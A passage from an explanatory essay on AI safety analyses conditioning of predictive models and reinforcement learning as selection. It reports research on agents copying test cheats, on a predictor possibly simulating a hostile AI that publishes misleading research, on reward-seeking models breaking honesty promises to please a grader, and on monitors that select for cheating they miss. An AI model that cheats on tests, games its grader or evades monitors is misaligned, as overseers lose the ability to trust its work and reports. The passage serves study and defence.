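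The effect carried over to other work in the same conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. We would expect these results if the cause is mostly in the context, since the model had not changed.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the rate depends heavily on the task.

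The instructions in these experiments prohibited cheating. For an agent that reads other agents' work, C includes whatever those agents have written, so a user who makes only modest requests may still be conditioning on something dangerous. Honest text in the context can help if it arrives early enough. When a teammate warned the others about the faulty test, only 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% still copied one that the record marked as accepted.

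## Who would have produced an exceptional output

A prompt can describe the result instead of the author, for example by asking for a paper that solves a famous problem. The model then has to infer the author. For ordinary work, the most likely author is a person. Hubinger and colleagues argue that if the requested text is impressive enough, its most likely author may be a hostile AI system.

### From the result to its cause

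Their main example is a user who wants help with AI safety. The user prompts a predictive model with the start of a paper, dated one year ahead, that fully solves the problem of aligning AI with what people want. The argument has four steps:

1. A good predictor weighs up what could have caused an observation and continues the text accordingly.
2. People very rarely produce exceptional work. A request for such work therefore moves weight from human authors to any other cause that would produce it more readily.
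3. One such cause is an AI system more capable than any person. Some of these systems might be hostile, and a hostile one could gain by publishing convincing research that misleads its readers.
4. The model's answer may then be its best guess at what a hostile system would write.

Chess shows how the likely author can change while the request stays the same. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game had most likely been played by exceptional people, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game was almost certainly the work of a machine.

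A model can imitate a hostile superintelligence even if its training data contains no text by one, as long as it gives some probability to one existing. The model need not be superintelligent itself. Hubinger and colleagues compare such a model to a human researcher who tries to write exactly what a hostile superintelligence would write. Nobody should trust that researcher's advice, even though the researcher has only human abilities.

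They also give a small piece of evidence from a version of GPT-3.5, which wrote a bland article about the future of AI and ended it by stating that an AI writer was the author. When the question of authorship came straight after the title, the model named "Sophia" instead. The article's style may have changed the model's inference about who wrote it, but this is one sample, and post-training might have made the model more likely to call itself an AI.

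### The odds

Let h be the probability that the model gives to a hidden, hostile AI, and x the probability that people would produce the requested work without one. If the AI would certainly produce it, then by Bayes' theorem

odds of an AI author to a human one = h : (1 − h) · x.

*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, an online essay from 2022, describes seeing an exceptional output as an update of 1 to x in favour of the AI, where x is the chance that people would produce such an output. If that chance is one in a million and the prior chance of a hidden AI is one in 10,000, the odds are about 100 to 1 that the AI is the author, a probability of about 99%.

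The hidden AI resembles the embezzlers with the immaculate books because it always satisfies the request. But the embezzlers and the couriers who gamed their labels were in the records. This harmful author may exist only as a hypothesis to which the model assigns some probability, so records of human behaviour that contain no misconduct don't rule it out.

The essay also calculates the rarest request that could be worth making. Its probability must exceed the odds of a hidden AI multiplied by the odds that the user would succeed without the model. If the user has an even chance of succeeding without it, the limit in this example is 1 in 10,000, and half of the answers at that limit would come from the AI. If the user has a 90% chance, the limit is 9 in 10,000. The essay advises staying well above the limit.

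These figures depend heavily on guesses. If the probability of a hidden AI is one in a billion, the AI's share of the answers falls from 99% to 0.1%. If the probability stays at one in 10,000 but only one such AI in 1,000 would produce the requested work, the share falls to 9%. Nobody has measured either quantity for a real model, so the 99% is an illustration rather than an estimate of the danger.

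### Trying to keep the author human

Hubinger and colleagues propose several ways to make a human author more likely. One is to describe a world in which AI progress has stopped, perhaps because a disaster destroyed the factories that make computer chips.

Suppose a user asks for the results of ten years of research, which people would have a 1 in 100 chance of achieving. The model assigns a 10% chance that someone builds a hostile AI during those years, and a one-in-a-million chance that one already exists in secret. Either AI would certainly produce convincing results. Given convincing results and no mention of a disaster, the probability that the author is an AI is 92%.

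Now the user adds news reports of a disaster that has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and reduces the chance of a new AI to 1 in 10,000. The probability of an AI author falls to 10%. But an AI that already exists could fake the news reports as well as the research. If the chance of such an AI is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in a million, the probability of an AI author is 91% even with the disaster, so adding the disaster barely helps. A more elaborate story would be worse, because every extra detail makes the human explanation less probable. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* therefore recommends the broadest condition that still gives the desired result.

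Another proposal is to train only on data from the past, when a hidden superintelligence was less plausible. The model would then have less training data and no recent knowledge. A developer could instead train on all the data and ask about an alternative past, but the data would include evidence against that past. The model might then treat the text as fiction or the evidence as manipulated.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) show in *Introducing talkie* how hard it is to keep later information out. They trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, for historical and scientific purposes. Despite a filter for anachronisms, the model could give details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. In basic language and arithmetic, it did about as well as a twin trained on modern web text, but it did worse on average, even after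 they allowed for questions that made no sense in 1930. Post-training then brought back modern influence because a current AI model judged the answers. A developer who only wanted to avoid AI authors could choose a much later cutoff, but would still have to find every misdated document.

A difficult request can also become several easier ones. Suppose again that the chance of a hidden AI is one in 10,000, and that a task with a one-in-a-million chance of human success splits into independent parts:

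| Separate requests | Chance that people succeed at each | Chance of an AI author for each | Chance of at least one AI author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 17% |
| 3 | 1 in 100 | 1% | 3% |
| 6 | 1 in 10 | 0.1% | 0.6% |

This is a large improvement, but many hard problems do not split this way, because each step needs the results of the one before. The risk also grows with the number of requests. If each request has a 1% chance of getting an AI author, 100 requests have a 63% chance of getting at least one. Hubinger and colleagues suggest comparing similar runs and taking a majority vote, which helps only if a single answer from a hostile author does no serious damage.

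Developers could also remove all AI-written text from the training data. A model that often reads about AI but never sees AI writing might learn that AI systems never write the text it has to predict. However, any AI text left in the data is evidence against that rule, and nobody knows how to make sure that a model learns the rule at all. A hostile AI might also persuade people to write what it wants, and that text would be dangerous even though a human wrote it.

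### How much to ask for

These precautions extend the range of safe requests, but only up to a point. Hubinger and colleagues describe two thresholds:

- The lower one is the ability of a median human. Up to this level, many people could have written the text, so a request for it gives little reason to infer anything else.
- The upper one is the most that any conceivable person or group of people could achieve. Between the two thresholds, careful conditioning might keep the author human.

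If a request is beyond the upper threshold, the author is almost certainly an AI, and they suggest that developers will need an entirely different method. Conditioning can reduce the danger from AI only if work between the two thresholds makes a difference that median-human work could not.

The last proposal is never to request more than the model can deliver, because a more extreme request then makes an AI author more likely without making the answer better. The user can write a list of increasingly improbable requests, test the quality of the answers to each, and stop when the quality no longer improves. Suppose that answers score 80 points both for a request that people would meet one time in 1,000 and for one they would meet one time in 10,000. If the chance of a hidden AI is one in 10,000, choosing the second request raises the chance of an AI author from 9% to 50% with no gain in quality.

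This is probably the most practical of the proposals, since it requires no invented disasters or special training data. But the user needs a reliable way to judge quality, and exceptional work is the hardest to judge. If quality keeps improving, the test gives no signal to stop, even when the likely author is no longer human. A user who does stop at the limit of human ability can exceed the demonstrators' average but can't go beyond that limit.

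### Would a model reason like this?

The argument does not require a model to contain an explicit list of causes. When a reader on the AI Alignment Forum questioned this part of the theory, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues replied that inferring causes from observations is a way of thinking about how a predictor might work, not a literal description of its mechanism. The chess network that distinguished strong players from weak ones shows that models can infer something about an author, but considering the possibility of a secret AI takeover is a big step beyond that.

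A commenter on *Conditioning Generative Models*, another online essay from 2022, doubted that predictors need to simulate anything, pointing out that AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold. Others disagreed about what a model that did reason about causes would infer. One thought a deceptive AI would be the most likely cause of a future in which people shun computers but still study AI safety. Another asked why that should be more likely than people simply doing something strange. The argument depends on which explanation is more likely, and neither commenter had a way to settle it.

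In practice, an exaggerated request often produces ordinary output. Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that no single solution exists. When they presented the title as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, the model wrote text that claimed to give a full solution but contained only generalities. Text with an impressive title may also be fiction or a joke, as may text that follows an exaggerated persona prompt.

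Suppose one in 1,000 texts with the requested features is a hoax, while the other figures stay at one in 10,000 for a hidden AI and one in a million for human success. The answer then has a 91% chance of being a hoax and a 9% chance of coming from the AI. Hubinger and colleagues expect to solve the fiction problem by adding evidence, such as expert reviews, news reports and signed endorsements. But if this evidence rules out hoaxes and the AI can fake it, the AI's share returns to 99%. Making the request more convincing may therefore replace a useless answer with a dangerous one.

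*Conditioning Generative Models* gives a similar example with Alice, "the world's best alignment researcher". Alice might be a genuine expert, an overconfident person who did well on a test, or a deceptive AI. The prompt could add that Alice has solved 47 open problems, and that three proof-checking programs and seven respected researchers have confirmed the solutions. This makes overconfidence less likely, but a deceptive AI could also have solved the problems or tampered with the checks. The essay suggests asking Alice for some of the proofs and checking them independently, which tests her ability but gives little evidence about her intentions.

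Another objection is that an assistant may no longer be a pure predictor after post-training. Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether their theory describes models trained on human feedback. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a 2025 essay by one of them, says that training on prediction alone has so far produced predictors and not agents with goals of their own, which supports the theory for base models.

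The essay also applies the argument to post-trained models. A weak model can play an AI character from fiction more successfully than it can play a real superintelligence, so training that rewards ability favours the fictional character. As models become more capable, training may instead favour their best guess at how a real superintelligence would behave. The essay predicts that a misaligned character based on such a guess would be much better at hiding its intentions. The misaligned characters that researchers had found by then were mostly of the fictional kind and easy to detect.

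### When the best work really is by AI

In 2026, AI produces some of the best new mathematics, as happened earlier in chess. When asked for a remarkable new proof, a model with recent training data should therefore assign a high probability to an AI author, even if it assigns a very low probability to a hidden superintelligence.

This makes a hostile author less likely, but it also makes the human record less useful as evidence of safety. Suppose that publicly known AI systems would produce a certain proof with a probability of 1 in 100, compared with one in a million for people, and that the chance of a hidden, hostile AI is still one in 10,000. The known systems then account for 99% of the probability and the hostile one for 1%, whereas without the known systems the hostile one would account for 99%. People account for only 0.01%, so evidence that they rarely do harm is almost no help in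 judging the likely author. Known AI systems have a much shorter record, and some of them cheat, as the agents with the faulty tests did.

The thresholds need adjusting too. Humans can play chess at grandmaster level, but the players in a game of that quality may well be machines, because machines play so many games. AI also writes a growing share of ordinary text. A request for work of a given quality therefore points to a human author only up to the level where AI authors become more common than human ones, which may be far below the best that people could do. An excellent proof from 1990 would almost certainly have a human author, but a user who asks for one will get only the mathematics of 1990. Similarly, removing AI text from the training data now removes some of the best examples.

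For mathematics, the author's identity may not matter much. Hubinger and colleagues considered accepting that the author might be hostile and asking only for proofs that a computer can check. They rejected this as a general solution because hardly any of the outputs people want from a powerful AI can be checked this way, and because the checker might have flaws. But if a reliable checker accepts a proof of exactly the theorem the user stated, the theorem is true whoever wrote the proof.

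Business plans, medical advice and safety research mostly have no such check. For these, Hubinger and colleagues suggest making a well-behaved AI author more likely, for example by describing a world in which all leading developers use a safe method. The user then has to know which methods are safe, and a false claim of safety in the prompt could lead the model to infer a mistake or manipulation. Making this change in the training data may work better, as Tice and colleagues' experiments with documents about well-behaved AI suggest. But those experiments used multiple-choice questions and a fairly small model, and no one has shown that the effect extends to requests for work beyond human ability.

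## Conditioning again and again, and reinforcement learning

Asking an imitator once for good work selects from what it can already produce. A developer can go further by repeatedly letting the imitator act, training it on the best results and asking for something even better. Each request may be for only a modest improvement, but the effects multiply, and the process starts to resemble reinforcement learning.

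### Learning from its own runs

*Online Decision Transformer* (2022) adds a second phase to the return-conditioned policies described earlier, in which the policy collects new data by exploring. In its general form, the loop has four steps:

1. Train a policy on recorded runs, with their returns as labels.
2. Ask it for a high return and let it act.
3. Label each new run with the return it actually earned, and add it to the data.
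4. Retrain the policy, raise the target and go back to step 2.

A general name for this is online generative modelling, where "online" means that the model keeps learning while it acts.

An exact imitator would discover nothing new this way. The best tenth of the best tenth of runs is the best hundredth, and the demonstrators could have produced every run in it. New behaviour has to come from the imitator departing from its demonstrators, whether by error or through deliberate randomness. According to *A Survey on Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the online decision transformer samples its actions instead of always choosing the same one, and uses a measure of how varied its runs are to help it explore.

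Yan, Schwing and Wang (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers*, show that requesting a return far from what the policy can expect to earn hampers online finetuning, so raising the target too fast can be counterproductive. Adding updates from TD3, a standard reinforcement learning method, improved the results, especially when the original records had low rewards. This is a practical reason to add direct optimisation to the loop when the demonstrators are poor.

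### How the bound weakens

Suppose that each round keeps the best fraction q of the latest imitator's runs and trains the next imitator on those alone. In a predictable world, no round makes any run more than 1/q times as probable. After n rounds, the rate of harm is therefore at most

P(B) / qⁿ.

With q = 0.1, two rounds have the same limit as one request for the best 1% of runs, and four rounds have the same limit as one request for the best 0.01%. A harm that the demonstrators cause in 1 run in 10,000 could therefore occur in 1 run in 1,000 after one round, 1 in 100 after two rounds, and every run after four.

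For an exact imitator, the loop is no worse than a single, more ambitious request. But a firm with 10,000 recorded shifts has only about one from the best ten-thousandth, too few to learn from. In the loop, the firm can generate as many runs as it likes in each round and get enough examples of the best tenth, so a shortage of examples no longer limits how ambitious its requests can be.

The errors of imitation grow in the same way. If each new imitator is within a total variation distance d of the runs it learned from, then

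new limit on harm = (old limit + d) / q.

If the demonstrators never cause a particular harm and d is 1 in 100,000, the limit is 0.01% after one round, 0.11% after two, 1.1% after three and 11% after four. These figures are for the worst case, in which the harm helps the score every time. If harmful runs are half as likely as others to qualify, their share halves with each round instead.

### Three ways to ask for more

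How fast the bound weakens depends on how the developer sets the target. If the target is a fixed score, nearly every run in the new data meets it after the first round, so repeating the request changes little. The factor stays near 1/P(C), and performance stops improving.

The target can also be a percentile, such as the best tenth of recent runs. It then rises as the runs improve, and each round acts as a new quantilizer. The limit P(B)/qⁿ assumes this kind of target.

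The third option is to weight each run's probability by e^R, where R is its reward. A return-conditioned model can do this if it also predicts P(R), how common each return is. A program then draws a return with probability proportional to P(R) · e^R and requests it from the model. This is more aggressive because it takes into account the size of the reward as well as its rank. Suppose one run in 10,000 uses a harmful trick that earns 10 points more than any other run, and the other runs all score about the same. The odds of the trick are then 0.0001 × e¹⁰, or about 2.2 to 1, so it appears in 69% of runs. Asking for the best tenth produces it in 0.1% of runs, however many points it earns.

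### The link to reinforcement learning

Weighting runs by e^R is also the exact solution to a common form of reinforcement learning, in which the developer maximises average reward minus the KL divergence from the original policy. Let P be the original distribution of runs, let Z be the sum of P(x) · e^R(x) over all runs, and let P*(x) = P(x) · e^R(x) / Z. For any other distribution Q,

average reward − KL(Q‖P) = the sum, over all runs x, of Q(x) · ln( P(x) · e^R(x) / Q(x) ) = ln Z − KL(Q‖P*).

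Z does not depend on Q, so the best Q is P*, which makes the last divergence zero. If the developer multiplies the KL penalty by β, the same proof gives weights of e^(R/β).

Ordinary conditioning is a special case. Give every run that satisfies C a reward of 0 and every other run a reward of minus infinity. The weights are then 1 and 0, and P* is P(x | C). So conditioning and reinforcement learning lie on one scale of selection pressure, which we can measure by how much more probable they can make a single run:

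| Method | Largest possible factor |
|---|---|
| plain imitation | 1 |
| best tenth, one round | 10 |
| best tenth, four rounds | 10,000 |
| rewards from 0 to 1, β = 0.1 | about 22,000 |
| rewards from 0 to 1, β = 0.05 | about 485 million |
| maximising reward without a penalty | no limit |

Repetition has a similar effect on both methods. Two rounds of weighting by e^(R/β) give the same result as one round of weighting by e^(2R/β). If a developer measures the KL penalty from the latest model instead of the original one, n rounds have the same effect as one round with β divided by n.

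The equivalence holds for ideal solutions. In practice, reinforcement learning searches for reward and may find the imitator's errors before it finds better work, as happened with the teacher who stopped replying.

### Is the loop any safer?

The loop still has some advantages over reinforcement learning from scratch. The first policy learns from records, so it does not have to try dangerous actions to find out that they are dangerous. The records also reflect standards that the score leaves out. If no courier in the data opens customers' parcels, an imitator is unlikely to start, even if doing so does not lower the score. New habits should also spread gradually, which gives people time to reject the first examples.

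The arithmetic partly supports this last hope. Even in the worst case, a harm takes four rounds to go from 1 run in 10,000 to every run. A firm that inspects 100 random runs after each round has a 10% chance of seeing the harm when its rate is 1 in 1,000, a 63% chance at 1 in 100 and near certainty at 1 in 10. It could then stop in time if its inspectors recognise the harm. If they don't, the harmful runs enter the data as successful examples. After a few rounds the harm is common in the data, so staying close to the data no longer protects against it.

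One proposed safeguard is to keep a fixed share h of human runs in the training data, for example half. The limit on harm in the data then changes with each round as follows:

new limit = h · P(B) + (1 − h) · old limit / q.

With h = 0.5 and q = 0.1, the worst-case share of requested runs that contain the harm still grows about fivefold per round, from 0.1% in the first round to 0.55%, 2.8%, 14%, 70% and finally 100%. Keeping half of the data human only delays reaching 100% from the fourth round to the sixth, because a request for the best tenth passes over the human half.

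The limit settles only if h is greater than 1 − q, which is 90% in this example. With 95% human data, the rate of harm never exceeds 1.9 times the demonstrators' rate in the training data, or 19 times in the requested runs. The same limits apply to excellent runs, so by Taylor's theorem about quantilizers, the loop can do no better than a single request for the best nineteenth of the demonstrators' runs. A share of human data large enough to preserve the guarantee therefore also removes most of the benefit of repeating the request, at least for an accurate imitator.

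### Robots that ask for better-than-usual actions

Robot developers already use a version of this loop. *π∗0.6* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) describes RECAP, a method for training a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The model is conditioned on each action's estimated advantage, which is how much more reward the action should lead to than the policy's usual behaviour in the same situation. The developers let the robot work, collect its runs and the corrections of people who step in, update the advantage estimates and train the model again. The resulting robots folded laundry in real homes, assembled boxes and made espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the amount of work done in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate.

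When the condition is advantage, the target rises as the policy improves, because "better than usual" becomes harder to achieve. If half of the policy's actions in a given situation count as better than usual in each round, one round can at most double the probability of any action there, but ten rounds can multiply it by about 1,000.

The human corrections are probably a better safeguard than a fixed share of old records, because they show what a person would do in the situations where the robot goes wrong. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that working in rounds also lets developers test each new policy independently on the robot before they continue. Both the corrections and the tests depend on someone noticing the problem.

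### What reinforcement learning selects

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robots to follow language models from large-scale imitation to reinforcement learning. Leading language models have passed human level in many areas of mathematics and programming, largely through reinforcement learning. Typically, the model makes several attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more probable. This amounts to repeatedly selecting the model's own successes and using them as the examples to imitate.

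A short equation describes what each round does to a trait that the score does not measure. Let ω(x) be the new probability of run x divided by its old probability, and let s(x) be 1 if the run has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. The average of ω under the old distribution is 1, so

change in the trait's frequency = average of ωs − (average of ω)(average of s) = Cov(ω, s).

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, point out that this is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. A trait spreads if the runs that have it tend to gain probability, whether or not it helped to earn the reward. The formula for conditioning also follows from this equation. In that case, ω is 1/P(C) for runs that satisfy the request and 0 for the rest, so the covariance equals P(B | C) − P(B).

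Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model by giving it multiple-choice arithmetic problems, each with an answer suggested by a user. They rewarded only correct answers and varied how often the suggestion was right. After 100 updates, models whose training suggestions had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. The equation closely matched the change. A model that is bad at arithmetic does better by following suggestions that are right at least half the time than by guessing among four options, so the reward unintentionally favoured deference.

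The starting frequency also matters. In a simulation by Soubki and colleagues, a trait that no run displayed could not spread. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds that a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning, when it has only learned from examples, helps predict its later alignment, but that the frequency of a behaviour can still change greatly. Combining the starting frequency with the advantage that the reward gives a behaviour made the predictions more accurate. Across 318 training runs, the gains that a related formula predicted for each part of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains.

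Some strategies, such as working out what the grader (the program or model that assigns the score) rewards and then doing that, succeed in almost every task. Suppose training makes 1,000 updates, divided evenly among 100 kinds of task, and each update raises the odds of any strategy it rewards by 1%. The odds of a strategy that works in only one kind of task rise by about 10%, while the odds of one that works in all of them rise by a factor of about 21,000. *Physics of RL*, an online essay, uses a toy model to reach a similar conclusion, that enough variety in the training can make reward-seeking dominant, however improbable it is at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a formal account of such pressures. It also predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing,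 favours strategies that work across tasks.

The clearest evidence for this comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. A model that wants to please its grader usually behaves like one that wants to do what its developers intend, so they created a conflict. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents according to which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The documents for the other copy reversed the two preferences. Each copy then faced a programming task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest:

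| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| early | 40% | 24% |
| late | 87% | 9% |

The late version almost always kept its promise if it believed that the grader valued honesty, so it was not simply more dishonest; its good behaviour had come to depend on the grader. On 14 sets of programming tasks with harmless choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks, the models also increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and leadership. The strength of the trend varied between tasks, and the results don't show how a released model with safety training would behave.

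The trend may not be universal. In the LessWrong post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models' training differed in many ways, so it is hard to tell which difference matters.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes test environments in which an automated scorer checks only whether an agent completed its task, so it rewards completion even when a person would have wanted the agent to stop. The paper adds that selection continues after training, for example, when a customer gives the next job to the agent that completed the last one.

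Penalising the cheating that a monitor catches selects for cheating that it misses. If one run in 10,000 cheats and the monitor misses one cheat in 100, removing the cheats it catches leaves one cheating run in a million, but six rounds of keeping the best tenth of runs could bring that back to every run. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, try something closer to the "bad" tags in pretraining. They let the model learn from the cheats that the monitor catches, but confine this learning to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. The deletion can also remove cheating that the monitor missed, presumably because the two kinds of cheating have something in common. So far they have tested this only with small models and simple monitors.
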